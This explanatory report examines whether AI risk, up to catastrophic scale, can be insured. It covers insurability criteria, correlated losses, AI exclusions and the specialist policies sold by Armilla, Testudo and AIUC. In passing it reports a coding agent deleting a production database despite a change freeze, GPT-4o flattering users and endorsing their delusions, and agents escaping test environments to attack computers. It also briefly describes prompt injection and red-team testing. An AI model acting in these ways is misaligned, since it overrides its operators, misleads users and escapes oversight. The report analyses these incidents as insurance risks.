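# Can catastrophic AI risk be insured? Where insurers stand

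## What makes a risk insurable, and why AI is a hard case

AI insurance covers harm that AI systems cause, such as when a chatbot promises a customer a refund that the airline never offered, a coding program deletes a company's database, or a diagnostic tool misses a tumour. The firms that build and use these systems want insurers to bear part of the cost, but insurers disagree about how much they can take on. Some exclude AI from their ordinary policies, others sell AI-specific ones, and almost all have doubts about covering the very largest losses.

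Part of the disagreement is over what "catastrophic" means. Insurers use the word for rare losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. People who write about AI policy usually mean harm to a whole society, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control any longer. Insurers already pay for $500 million disasters, but they could not pay for a pandemic.

### How liability insurance works

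Most of the argument concerns liability insurance, which pays when a business has harmed someone who then makes a claim. The business pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays for lawyers and damages up to a set limit. A policy may also contain exclusions, which are clauses that remove some types of loss from cover. Other policies, such as cyber insurance, also pay for harm to the buyer's own systems and income.

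Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, divide a sound premium into expected claims, a safety loading to cover errors in that estimate and worse-than-average years, and the insurer's expenses. The insurer must also hold capital for years when claims are far above average, and the premium must give investors a return on that capital. Solvency rules typically require enough capital to cover the worst year in 200.

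An insurer that does not want to keep all of a risk buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Capacity is the total cover that insurers and reinsurers can and will provide for a risk. Several insurers usually each cover part of a large client's risk, as separate syndicates of investors do at Lloyd's of London.

Many current business policies do not mention AI. If such a policy would still pay for a loss caused by an AI system, the cover is "silent". If a policy expressly covers such losses, with stated triggers and limits, the cover is "affirmative". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight, was in silent cover. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in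 this market. Silent cover is a problem for insurers because they owe claims for a risk they never charged for.

Insurers in the United States cannot always change their policies at will. They must generally file the wording of standard business policies with each state's insurance department. Some departments must approve new wording before an insurer uses it, while others review it afterwards. Specialist "surplus lines" insurance, which includes much of Lloyd's American business, is largely exempt from this review. Insurers in the standard market therefore introduce AI exclusions state by state. Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb had won approval for theirs by April 2026.

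### The conditions of insurability

Insurance economists commonly test a new risk against nine criteria from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies them to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The report was written for the Geneva Association, a worldwide body of insurance chief executives.

| Criterion | What it requires | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
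|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Independent, predictable losses | Hard to tell whether failures occur at random |
| Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | Moderate | Potentially high, from fines or misinformation |
| Loss frequency | Enough events to estimate from | Too little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
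| Information asymmetry | Limited moral hazard and adverse selection | Insurers struggle to verify how clients manage AI |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, yet affordable | Extra charge for uncertainty, hard on small firms |
| Cover limits | High enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover consistent with society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
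| Legal restrictions | Law that permits the cover and is stable | Copyright, liability and AI rules still in motion |

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once an insurer bears the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual remedies: deductibles that leave customers with part of each loss, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, monitoring, and cover that depends on safe practices. Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers are keenest to buy, while careful ones find the common price too high and stay away. There is a hint of this in a survey, reported by Jia and colleagues, of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, but demand was stronger among firms that used generative AI often or had already suffered a severe failure.

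In its summary of the assessment by Jia and colleagues, the Geneva Association (2026) identifies maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. Martin Eling co-wrote both that assessment and the 2015 study of cyber risk by Biener and colleagues, which considered maximum and average losses manageable, partly because insurers cap them. A $50 million limit would have covered 92% of the study's 994 cases in full. The harsher ratings for AI are not based on a comparable body of claims, and Jia and colleagues call their assessment subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion.

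### Independent and correlated losses

Of these conditions, independence affects the price of cover most. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% annual chance of a full loss. It should expect 100 claims a year, totalling $100 million, so it needs $10,000 from each customer before expenses and the cost of capital. If the losses are connected, that average stays the same, but the total varies more from year to year.

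If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of total yearly claims is $1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $10 million. In a one-in-200 bad year, claims reach roughly $127 million, so the insurer needs about $27 million of capital beyond its expected claims.

Now suppose one shared fault triggers either every policy or none. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. The standard deviation is $10 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $995 million, and the extra capital comes to $9.9 billion. If investors want 8% a year on that money, capital adds about $216 to each premium when losses are independent and about $79,000 when they are shared. Expected claims are $10,000 per policy in both cases, so with shared losses the premium would be about $89,000 for $1 million of cover against a 1% risk, which hardly anybody would pay.

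Real portfolios lie somewhere between these two cases, and even a small correlation matters. If every pair of policies has a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + 9,999ρ times what it would be under independence. A correlation of only 0.01 therefore raises the standard deviation tenfold, to about $100 million. Selling more policies doesn't solve this, because independent losses average out as the pool grows (the law of large numbers) but the common part of the loss does not. Policy limits cap the size of each claim but not the number of claims that arrive together. Insurers call the risk of many claims arriving together accumulation risk.

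### Where AI strains the conditions

The most common complaint is the shortage of past losses. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) call it the core challenge, and Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) pairs it with insurers' fear that the costs could be exceedingly high. The shortage does not necessarily make AI risk uninsurable. Insurers also had very little data on nuclear power, yet Trout and colleagues report that insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put it at one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

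Reactors, however, change slowly, while AI systems change fast. The length of task that a coding agent can complete alone was doubling roughly every four months when Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026. At that pace it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and a claim from two years ago involves a product that hardly exists any more. They want underwriters to test the customer's current system instead of relying on old claims. That seems right, but a test in January is also a weak guide to the system the customer will be running in December. The fast pace does help in one way, because developers replace faulty components within months, so claims from a hidden defect have less time to accumulate.

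The law is also changing. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over its training data. Econofact notes that the settlement left the underlying legal question open. This is worse for insurers than ordinary uncertainty because a single appeal ruling that widens liability can raise the cost of thousands of policies on the same day, much like the shared software fault in the worked example.

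Dependence on a few models also makes AI risk hard to insure. Trout and colleagues say that three model developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments, but the source they cite measured something narrower. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that the three had 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the paid connections by which one company's software calls another's model. They surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and weighted the answers by each firm's scale, so the figure approximates spending rather than the number of deployments. They work for Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that is an investor in Anthropic. The exact share is uncertain, but there is little doubt that use is concentrated among a few developers.

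Nobody has good figures on how many policies a fault at one AI developer would affect, and the arithmetic above shows how much depends on that number. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their delusions, and every product on that model was exposed until the company reversed the change a week later. But a fault at a company with 40% of the market would not necessarily affect 40% of policies, because each developer runs several families of models with different weaknesses and, according to Trout and colleagues, most firms that build applications keep a rival's model ready as a backup. Cloud computing is another common dependency, since three companies supply roughly 60% of the computing and storage that AI agents run on.

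### Three sizes of loss

Whether an AI risk is insurable depends on the kind of risk, because a wrong refund, a faulty update at a model developer and an engineered pandemic make different conditions for insurance harder to meet.

A single error harms one firm or its customers. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a client's production database after being told to freeze all changes. Losses like these are mostly independent, and a policy limit caps what the insurer pays. They are hard to estimate because the insurer has few comparable claims, and it cannot easily see which customers supervise their systems. Trout and colleagues think a healthy market can handle such losses, and their rough index offers some support. From 2023 to 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%, because reported incidents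 about doubled each year while usage grew by some 350% a year. They warn that the data are noisy and cover only three years. Severity, however, seems to be rising. Claims now include wrongful-death suits, and in 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash that involved its driving software. A portfolio of independent claims can still absorb an award of that size if the policy limits are sensible.

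A correlated loss begins with one cause and reaches many firms at once. The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a defective update to widely used security software crashed computers around the world and cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. Even if each firm's claim is modest, the losses are not independent, so the risk also fails the tests of maximum loss and affordable premium, for the reasons in the worked example. Correlation has been weaker in the cyber insurance record than in theory, where Biener and colleagues found that only 16.8% of their incidents were linked to a loss at another firm. But their data end in 2009, before most companies had moved their systems to a handful of cloud providers, so the finding offers little reassurance. Insurers currently reduce their exposure by excluding large outages at model developers and keeping coverage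 limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters of up to about $50 billion.

Society-wide losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and Trout and colleagues class anything above $50 billion as all but uninsurable by private markets. For comparison, they cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and COVID-19, which caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses. Worldwide premiums for cyber insurance are about $16 billion a year after more than two decades of growth. Society-wide AI losses fail nearly every condition for insurability. Insurers have no frequency to estimate, the maximum loss has no useful bound, the losses would occur everywhere at once, and the company at fault would go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims.

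Better modelling would help with part of this. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. One scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI, though they concede that one AI disaster might set off others and grow larger than most terrorist attacks. The exercise would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability, and insurers need both to set a premium. Even if they knew both, private insurers would not have enough capital to cover losses on this scale, so proposals for insuring them rely on a government backstop, an advance commitment by the state to pay part of them.

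## Insurers that exclude AI losses, and their reasons

In 2025 some American insurers began to exclude AI losses from policies that had never mentioned AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for three types of liability policy: directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders; errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work; and fiduciary insurance, which protects the people who run employee benefit plans. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026.

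That November, the Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims over AI tools such as chatbots and agents. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase. But AIG also said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately; it wanted the wording ready in case it needed it.

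### What the exclusions remove

Most American businesses carry a commercial general liability policy. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a group of wrongs that includes defamation. A separate products and completed operations form covers injury or damage from goods a business has sold and work it has finished.

Suppose a kitchen retailer's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a rival shop is under investigation for fraud, and the rival sues for defamation. The chatbot also gives another customer wrong instructions for fitting a dishwasher, and the kitchen floods.

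| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes | Defamation claim | Flood claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Injury, damage and defamation arising out of generative AI | No cover | No cover |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | No cover | Cover remains |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI | No effect, since this form never covered defamation | No cover |
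| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary | Any claim based on actual or alleged use of AI | General liability cover remains, D&O and E&O cover goes | General liability cover remains, D&O and E&O cover goes |

The defamation case is realistic. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for more than $110 million after an AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state attorney general was suing the company. According to the complaint, customers cancelled contracts and the company lost $25 million of sales in 2024. A retailer facing a smaller lawsuit of this kind would normally expect Coverage B to pay for its lawyers and any damages, but the retailer would have to pay for both itself if its policy included CG 40 47 or CG 40 48.

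The ISO forms share one definition of generative AI. Form CG 40 48, *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence (Coverage B Only)* (Insurance Services Office, 2025), defines it as a machine-learning model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". A chatbot plainly qualifies, but a camera that inspects parts on a production line and returns "pass" or "fail" might not. AI Central thinks the definition is broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. But Big I, the trade association of independent insurance agents, distinguishes generative AI from "regular" AI that processes data and makes decisions (*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

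Berkley's wording avoids that question because it applies to every kind of AI. It also applies to use "by any person or entity", so the AI need not belong to the policyholder. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion extends to a company's internal rules on AI and to a failure to recognise content that somebody else made with AI. This last part could matter if shareholders sued a company's directors over a fraud like the one at the engineering firm Arup, which lost £20 million when fraudsters used a digital clone of an executive to deceive its staff on a video call. Berkley's exclusion could apply even if the company had used no AI itself.

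The word "alleged" makes the exclusion even wider. Liability policies usually pay to defend a lawsuit even when it is baseless. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that under Berkley's wording a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved for the exclusion to apply. A company could therefore lose coverage for its legal defence over an accusation it later disproves.

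### Forms filed, approved and attached

An exclusion affects a customer only once the insurer attaches it to that customer's policy, normally at the yearly renewal. Many reports in 2026 described state filings and approvals as if policies had already changed.

There is good evidence that many insurers filed to exclude AI losses and that regulators mostly agreed. CSIS puts the number of insurers at more than 60 in 2026, and names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, Tokio Marine and Fairfax as well as the three in the Financial Times report. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that states had approved over 80% of the requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which relays those findings, says that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had asked to exclude AI from general liability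 policies and that exclusions began taking effect in January. These reports establish that big insurers obtained the right to use such wording, but not how many customers of Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb or Travelers have lost cover.

The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. A month later, a headline in the same publication presented these records as policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). But a record is a filing in one state. If 60 insurers each filed a single form in 49 states and the District of Columbia, they would create 3,000 records before attaching the form to any policy.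 The number of policies with the exclusion could be in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

Filings also omit most surplus lines insurers. Big I reports that some were using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect.

Late in the year, people close to the market were still unsure how widely insurers had adopted the exclusions. In April, *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) described the changes to policy wording as at an early stage. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. In November, Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that gathers evidence for AI underwriters, cautioned in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*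 (Hinton, 2026) that "just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented". She also said that many companies had already lost AI cover without knowing it, which is hard to establish without knowing how many insurers have adopted the exclusions.

George Lewin-Smith, whose firm Testudo sells AI cover to companies that lose it elsewhere, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would "immediately employ" the ISO exclusions. That forecast looks wrong, or at least premature, because adoption has been slow in 2026. Adoption could still speed up in 2027, since an insurer that won approval in spring can attach the form only as each policy comes up for renewal. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption in most types of policy.

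### The case for excluding AI

Insurers that exclude AI losses can fairly say that their premiums don't include a charge for them. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Lam argues that underwriters who cannot exclude such a risk may refuse the customer entirely. An exclusion would then let a customer such as a kitchen retailer keep its cover for ordinary accidents, and spare businesses that use little AI from paying for the losses of those that rely on it.

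Insurers also struggle to work out what to charge. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software with AI features, will not insure large language models such as ChatGPT and calls their output "a black box". Mosaic's refusal is stronger evidence than most because the company wants AI business. The behaviour of newer systems makes pricing harder still. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies' computers without instruction.

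In the Financial Times, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon gave the best-known argument for excluding AI losses. He said insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent went wrong, but not an AI provider's error that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The size of each claim matters as well as the number. Ten thousand claims of $50,000 come to $500 million, which is no more than the single loss Kalinich considers bearable. At $1 million each, they come to $10 billion. An insurer usually has no record of which of its small customers depend on the same model, so it might not learn the size of its exposure until the claims come in.

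This is a strong argument, but it supports a much narrower exclusion than the ISO forms or Berkley's. The claim over the retailer's defamatory chatbot is independent of other customers' claims, so an insurer worried about accumulation could cover it and exclude only events that affect many customers at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has done roughly this in some policies, covering certain AI incidents but not "widespread" ones. To justify excluding everything, insurers have to rely on the lack of data and the opacity of the models. An exclusion for widespread events alone would lead to disputes over whether a thousand similar errors had one cause.

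The growth in litigation is weaker support for AI exclusions than it first appears. According to Testudo, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. But the starting number was small, and many of the suits would fall outside general liability cover. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%, according to figures from the broker Gallagher reported in Insurance Journal. Standard general liability policies do not cover patent infringement, and they cover copyright infringement only in advertising. The suits matter more for D&O insurers, because shareholder claims can be expensive even if no AI system malfunctions. The law blog Policyholder Pulse cites a case against the data company Innodata, in which shareholders allege that they were misled about its AI.

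### Gaps in cover and disputes over wording

The most obvious objection is that exclusions leave businesses without cover they thought they had. A contractor, for example, may need to prove it has liability insurance before bidding for work. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion could put contractors in breach of their contracts or disqualify them from bids. According to Trades Coverage, no insurer in the standard market sells a replacement for the lost cover.

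CSIS overstates the gap in coverage. To show that insurers are withdrawing from AI, it reproduces a chart, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 types of AI risk with eight types of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the chart dates from October 2025 or earlier, before the ISO forms took effect, and most of the 90 exclusions have little to do with AI. For example, general liability policies don't cover patent claims of any kind, and other policies don't need to cover discrimination because employment policies do. A fair measure of the withdrawal would count only the combinations that insurers have stopped covering.

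CSIS argues more persuasively that an insurer that excludes AI gives up the chance to require safer practices, as insurers have often done with fire precautions in buildings. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, also urges insurers to encourage careful use rather than exclude AI. But insurers do not yet know which practices to require. Kenneally examined 357 AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. Multi-factor login, for example, does not stop an authorised chatbot from inventing a fact. Kenneally's company sells a remedy for this problem, and the sample includes only publicly reported incidents, but the result suggests that insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber questionnaires.

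All three ISO forms depend on the phrase "arising out of". Suppose the retailer's marketing manager asks a language model for a draft advertisement, rewrites half of it, and publishes a false statement about the rival shop. Gallagher warns that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI is only one contributing factor. Many American courts read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link, but courts also tend to read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer that wrote them, so the retailer could not know in advance whether it was covered. As more staff draft more of their work with AI, the same exclusion would also apply to a growing share of ordinary claims, even if its wording stayed the same.

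Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls the exclusions a rational response to uncertainty but expects them to produce a new generation of disputes. McMullin said in July that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret them, and thought the first disputes would concern E&O and D&O policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told investors in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that AI is often just a new form of an old risk, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes of a loss. Marsh is paid to arrange insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad. Doyle also said that there had been very few AI claims so far, which weakens the case for urgent exclusions but also gives insurers little to base a price on.

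If a policy is silent on AI, coverage remains uncertain because the insurer can still argue that a large AI loss falls outside what the policy was meant to cover. Insurers and policyholders would both benefit from wording that specifies which AI losses are covered and which are excluded. The ISO forms specify only the exclusions.

### What an exclusion proves

Berkley's exclusion removes every AI claim from three types of policy. Of the new exclusions, it comes closest to an expert judgment that AI is uninsurable, but it shows only that Berkley does not want those claims in those policies at current premiums. Berkley might take the same risk for a higher premium, or another insurer might.

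AIG's filing is better understood as a way to keep open the option of excluding AI losses later. State review takes time, so an insurer that waits for a disaster before filing could spend months covering a risk it wants to drop. Filing early costs little and doesn't oblige the insurer to use the exclusion. Lam describes the appeal of the ISO forms similarly, as extra flexibility for underwriters. If most insurers think this way, filings should far outnumber policies with exclusions attached, which is consistent with the patchy evidence from 2026.

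Exclusions can also lead to a separate product. About 20 years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced, so they excluded those losses and then sold cyber insurance to cover them. Lyons sees the same pattern in AI, only faster, and the law firm Fenwick draws the same comparison. Chubb has both sought exclusions and offered limited AI cover, which fits the pattern. But replacement cover may come slowly. CSIS says the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, and Kenneally finds that AI exclusions are spreading faster than policies that expressly cover AI.

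For most of the insurers that filed in 2026, the most likely reason is that they wanted the option to exclude AI losses. Their next few rounds of renewals will be more informative than their filings. An insurer that adds the exclusion but sells the cover back for an extra premium evidently thinks it can price AI risk, while one that doesn't offer to sell it back may not think so. Readers could infer little about catastrophes from the wording in either case, because the ISO forms exclude losses regardless of size, treating a $5,000 defamation claim the same way as a fault that hits 10,000 firms.

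## Insurers that sell AI cover, and what they leave out

Businesses that lose AI cover at renewal can buy some of it back, mostly from small specialist firms. These firms design the policy and assess the customer, while larger insurers pay the claims. Lloyd's calls such a firm a coverholder if syndicates have authorised it to sell insurance on their behalf.

### The products on sale

Armilla, a Canadian coverholder that also assesses AI models, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025. Armilla (2025) names Chaucer as one of the Lloyd's underwriters behind it, and InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance* identifies Chaucer as the lead. According to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*, the policy pays legal costs and damages when a customer's AI fails to perform as intended, including when it hallucinates (presents false statements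 as fact). In January 2026 the limit rose to $25 million per organisation, and Armilla (2026) says the policy now also covers damage to other people's property and some regulatory fines.

Armilla calls this "all risks" cover. Such policies still have exclusions, but the announcement lists none.

Armilla and Chaucer also sell a package called Vanguard AI, which separates AI losses from cyber losses. Chaucer's policy covers breaches and outages, and Armilla's covers errors by the AI where no "cyber event" has occurred. Losses from a prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, could be hard to classify. The attacker hijacks the agent without breaking into any system, so neither policy might seem to cover the loss.

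Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, sells a narrower policy that covers third-party claims over AI-generated output, such as a claim by the rival shop that the retailer's chatbot defamed. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's* gives the limit at launch as $8.5 million. After Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing the product, Atrium gave the limit as $9.25 million.

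The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) maintains a certification standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and insurers offer cover to companies that pass. The first was ElevenLabs, which sells software for building voice agents that answer the telephone. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding. Fortune (2025) reports that its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

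| | Armilla | AIUC-1 policy for ElevenLabs | Testudo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the risk | Lloyd's underwriters led by Chaucer | Insurers that ElevenLabs does not name | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |
| What triggers payment | AI that fails to perform as intended and causes a loss | An agent's error, such as wrong information to a customer | A third party's claim over AI-generated output |
| Highest limit | $25 million | Not in the announcement | $9.25 million |
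| Assessment | Independent certification of the AI system | More than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures | Risk scoring and litigation data |

The reinsurer Munich Re has also entered the market through its subsidiary HSB. Insure Your Agent, an anonymous website, says that HSB launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026 and distributes it through other insurers. If that is right, the cover could reach many firms that would never approach a specialist at Lloyd's.

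Buyers can find the coverage limits of these policies in press releases, but they would need to read the policy wording to find the exclusions. Many of the policies probably contain the exclusion Trout and colleagues describe, for large outages at model developers.

### One policy, from test to claim

ElevenLabs put its voice agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitated documented failures, such as hallucinations and prompt injections, to see whether the agents would repeat them. Companies that build on its software can seek their own certificates, and ElevenLabs says its built-in safeguards take them up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer's agent, which answers property enquiries, passed in four weeks.

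This is a far closer inspection than a questionnaire, but 5,835 tests are few compared with the number of calls the agents handle. Even if the agents had passed every test, and the tests resembled ordinary calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,950. ElevenLabs says its software powers more than three million agents. If each took one call a day, about 1,500 calls would fail daily at that rate. Most failures would harm nobody, but insurers cannot tell from the tests how many would lead to a claim.

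Suppose the property agent tells a caller who uses a wheelchair that a flat has step-free access. The caller signs a lease, finds a flight of stairs and sues. ElevenLabs does not describe a claim, but Trout and colleagues set out how insurers should handle one. First, a technical team isolates the agent or restores an earlier version, so that it does not mislead the next caller. A claims adjuster then checks the logs to see what the caller asked, what records the agent consulted and what it answered. The adjuster also compares the company's safeguards with those it promised when it bought the policy.

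The adjuster must also find out where the error began. One way is to ask the underlying language model the same question without the company's instructions and data. The fault lies with the company if its property database wrongly listed step-free access, and with the model developer if the model generated the false claim itself.

That distinction could decide whether the insurer pays. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from upstream model failures for now, and their examples include hallucinations as well as outages and systemic defects. If read broadly, this exclusion would remove the loss that buyers of AI insurance most want to cover. Like the ISO exclusions, it would also exclude more than is needed to limit accumulation risk, since this caller's claim is independent of other customers' claims.

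Trout and colleagues ask for narrow wording, but they admit that an upstream exclusion is effectively unenforceable without detailed logs and that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. In a $20,000 dispute, the insurer may have to decide whether to pay without being able to establish the cause.

### Pricing from tests

Insurers normally start with small limits, collect claims data and raise the limits as their estimates improve. Because claims data on AI goes out of date quickly, Trout and colleagues would instead base the price on the system the customer is running now. Their formula multiplies the likely cost of an incident, its probability per use and the amount of use, then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk.

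Suppose a voice agent handles a million calls a year. If one call in 100,000 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $20,000, the insurer expects ten claims and $200,000 of losses. If good safeguards reduce this figure by 20%, a risky industry then raises it by 50% and accumulation risk adds a further 25%, the total becomes $300,000. A 10% profit margin brings the premium to about $333,000.

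Insurers could use ordinary claims to estimate cost, since a defamatory advert does similar damage whether a person or a model wrote it. Red teaming, in which testers try to break a system, indicates how bad an incident could get, and performance tests under normal conditions measure the error rate. To measure the amount of use, Trout and colleagues want model developers to share usage data with insurers, much as some motor insurers track how customers drive.

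Testing lets insurers charge different premiums to two companies that run the same model with very different safeguards, while pricing by industry average would give both the same premium. Discounts could also pay for better engineering. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

The weak point is the estimate of one claim per 100,000 calls. Tests measure how often an agent makes a mistake, but a mistake leads to a claim only if somebody relies on it, loses money, notices and complains. To estimate how often that happens, insurers need the loss records that the method was supposed to replace. If the true rate were one claim per 10,000 calls, the premium should have been $3.3 million.

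Testudo's platform monitors AI risks using litigation data, according to Insurance Times. Lawsuits show which mistakes people sue over, but they involve older systems and are little help in judging how well a particular customer has built its agent. An insurer would do best to combine litigation data with an assessment of the customer's agent, though its first prices would still be educated guesses.

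### The forecast for 2030

Large companies usually buy insurance in a "tower", in which different insurers cover successive layers of a loss. Trout and colleagues believe that towers for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. The highest current limit they report is $50 million, so even a $1 billion tower would be 20 times as large. They describe current products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

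The forecast depends on insurers working together to pool data on incidents, model large failures, agree on standards and policy wording, test and monitor customers, and investigate claims properly. American law already lets insurers share claims data, so the main obstacle is that each hopes to profit from knowing something its rivals don't. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing venture only in 2021. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to act on the same competitive motive by default, so their forecast describes what the industry could do rather than what it probably will do.

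The report's forecast depends on its advice about upstream failures. If 50 companies each had a $1 billion tower and one faulty model update exhausted them all, the bill would be $50 billion, about the most the report expects private markets to handle. Insurers could offer towers of that size more safely if they excluded such updates, but customers might then have no cover for a supplier's mistakes, despite having billions of dollars of cover for their own.

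AIUC has a direct interest in this plan. Four of the report's listed authors work there, including the lead author. The report says that insurers need frequent updates and regular performance tests. Of the four AI standards it compares, it lists only AIUC-1 as having quarterly revisions and required test scores. The report discloses the conflict, but it counts three AIUC employees while the title page lists four. It also concedes that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the alternatives.

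The other authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the report, they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Four work for QBE, one of Testudo's backers, and so have interests of their own. Another author, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, warned that insurers could not bear 10,000 simultaneous losses from one AI provider. That warning is consistent with supporting this plan, which excludes those losses.

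### How closely insurers check

The tests will improve pricing only if underwriters require them. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage Lloyd's syndicates, collected 144 responses to a survey on AI losses, nearly all from underwriters. In 45% of responses, underwriters judged that clients' risk management reduced AI risk to an acceptable level in most cases. In another 37%, they considered it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in 18% they called it inadequate.

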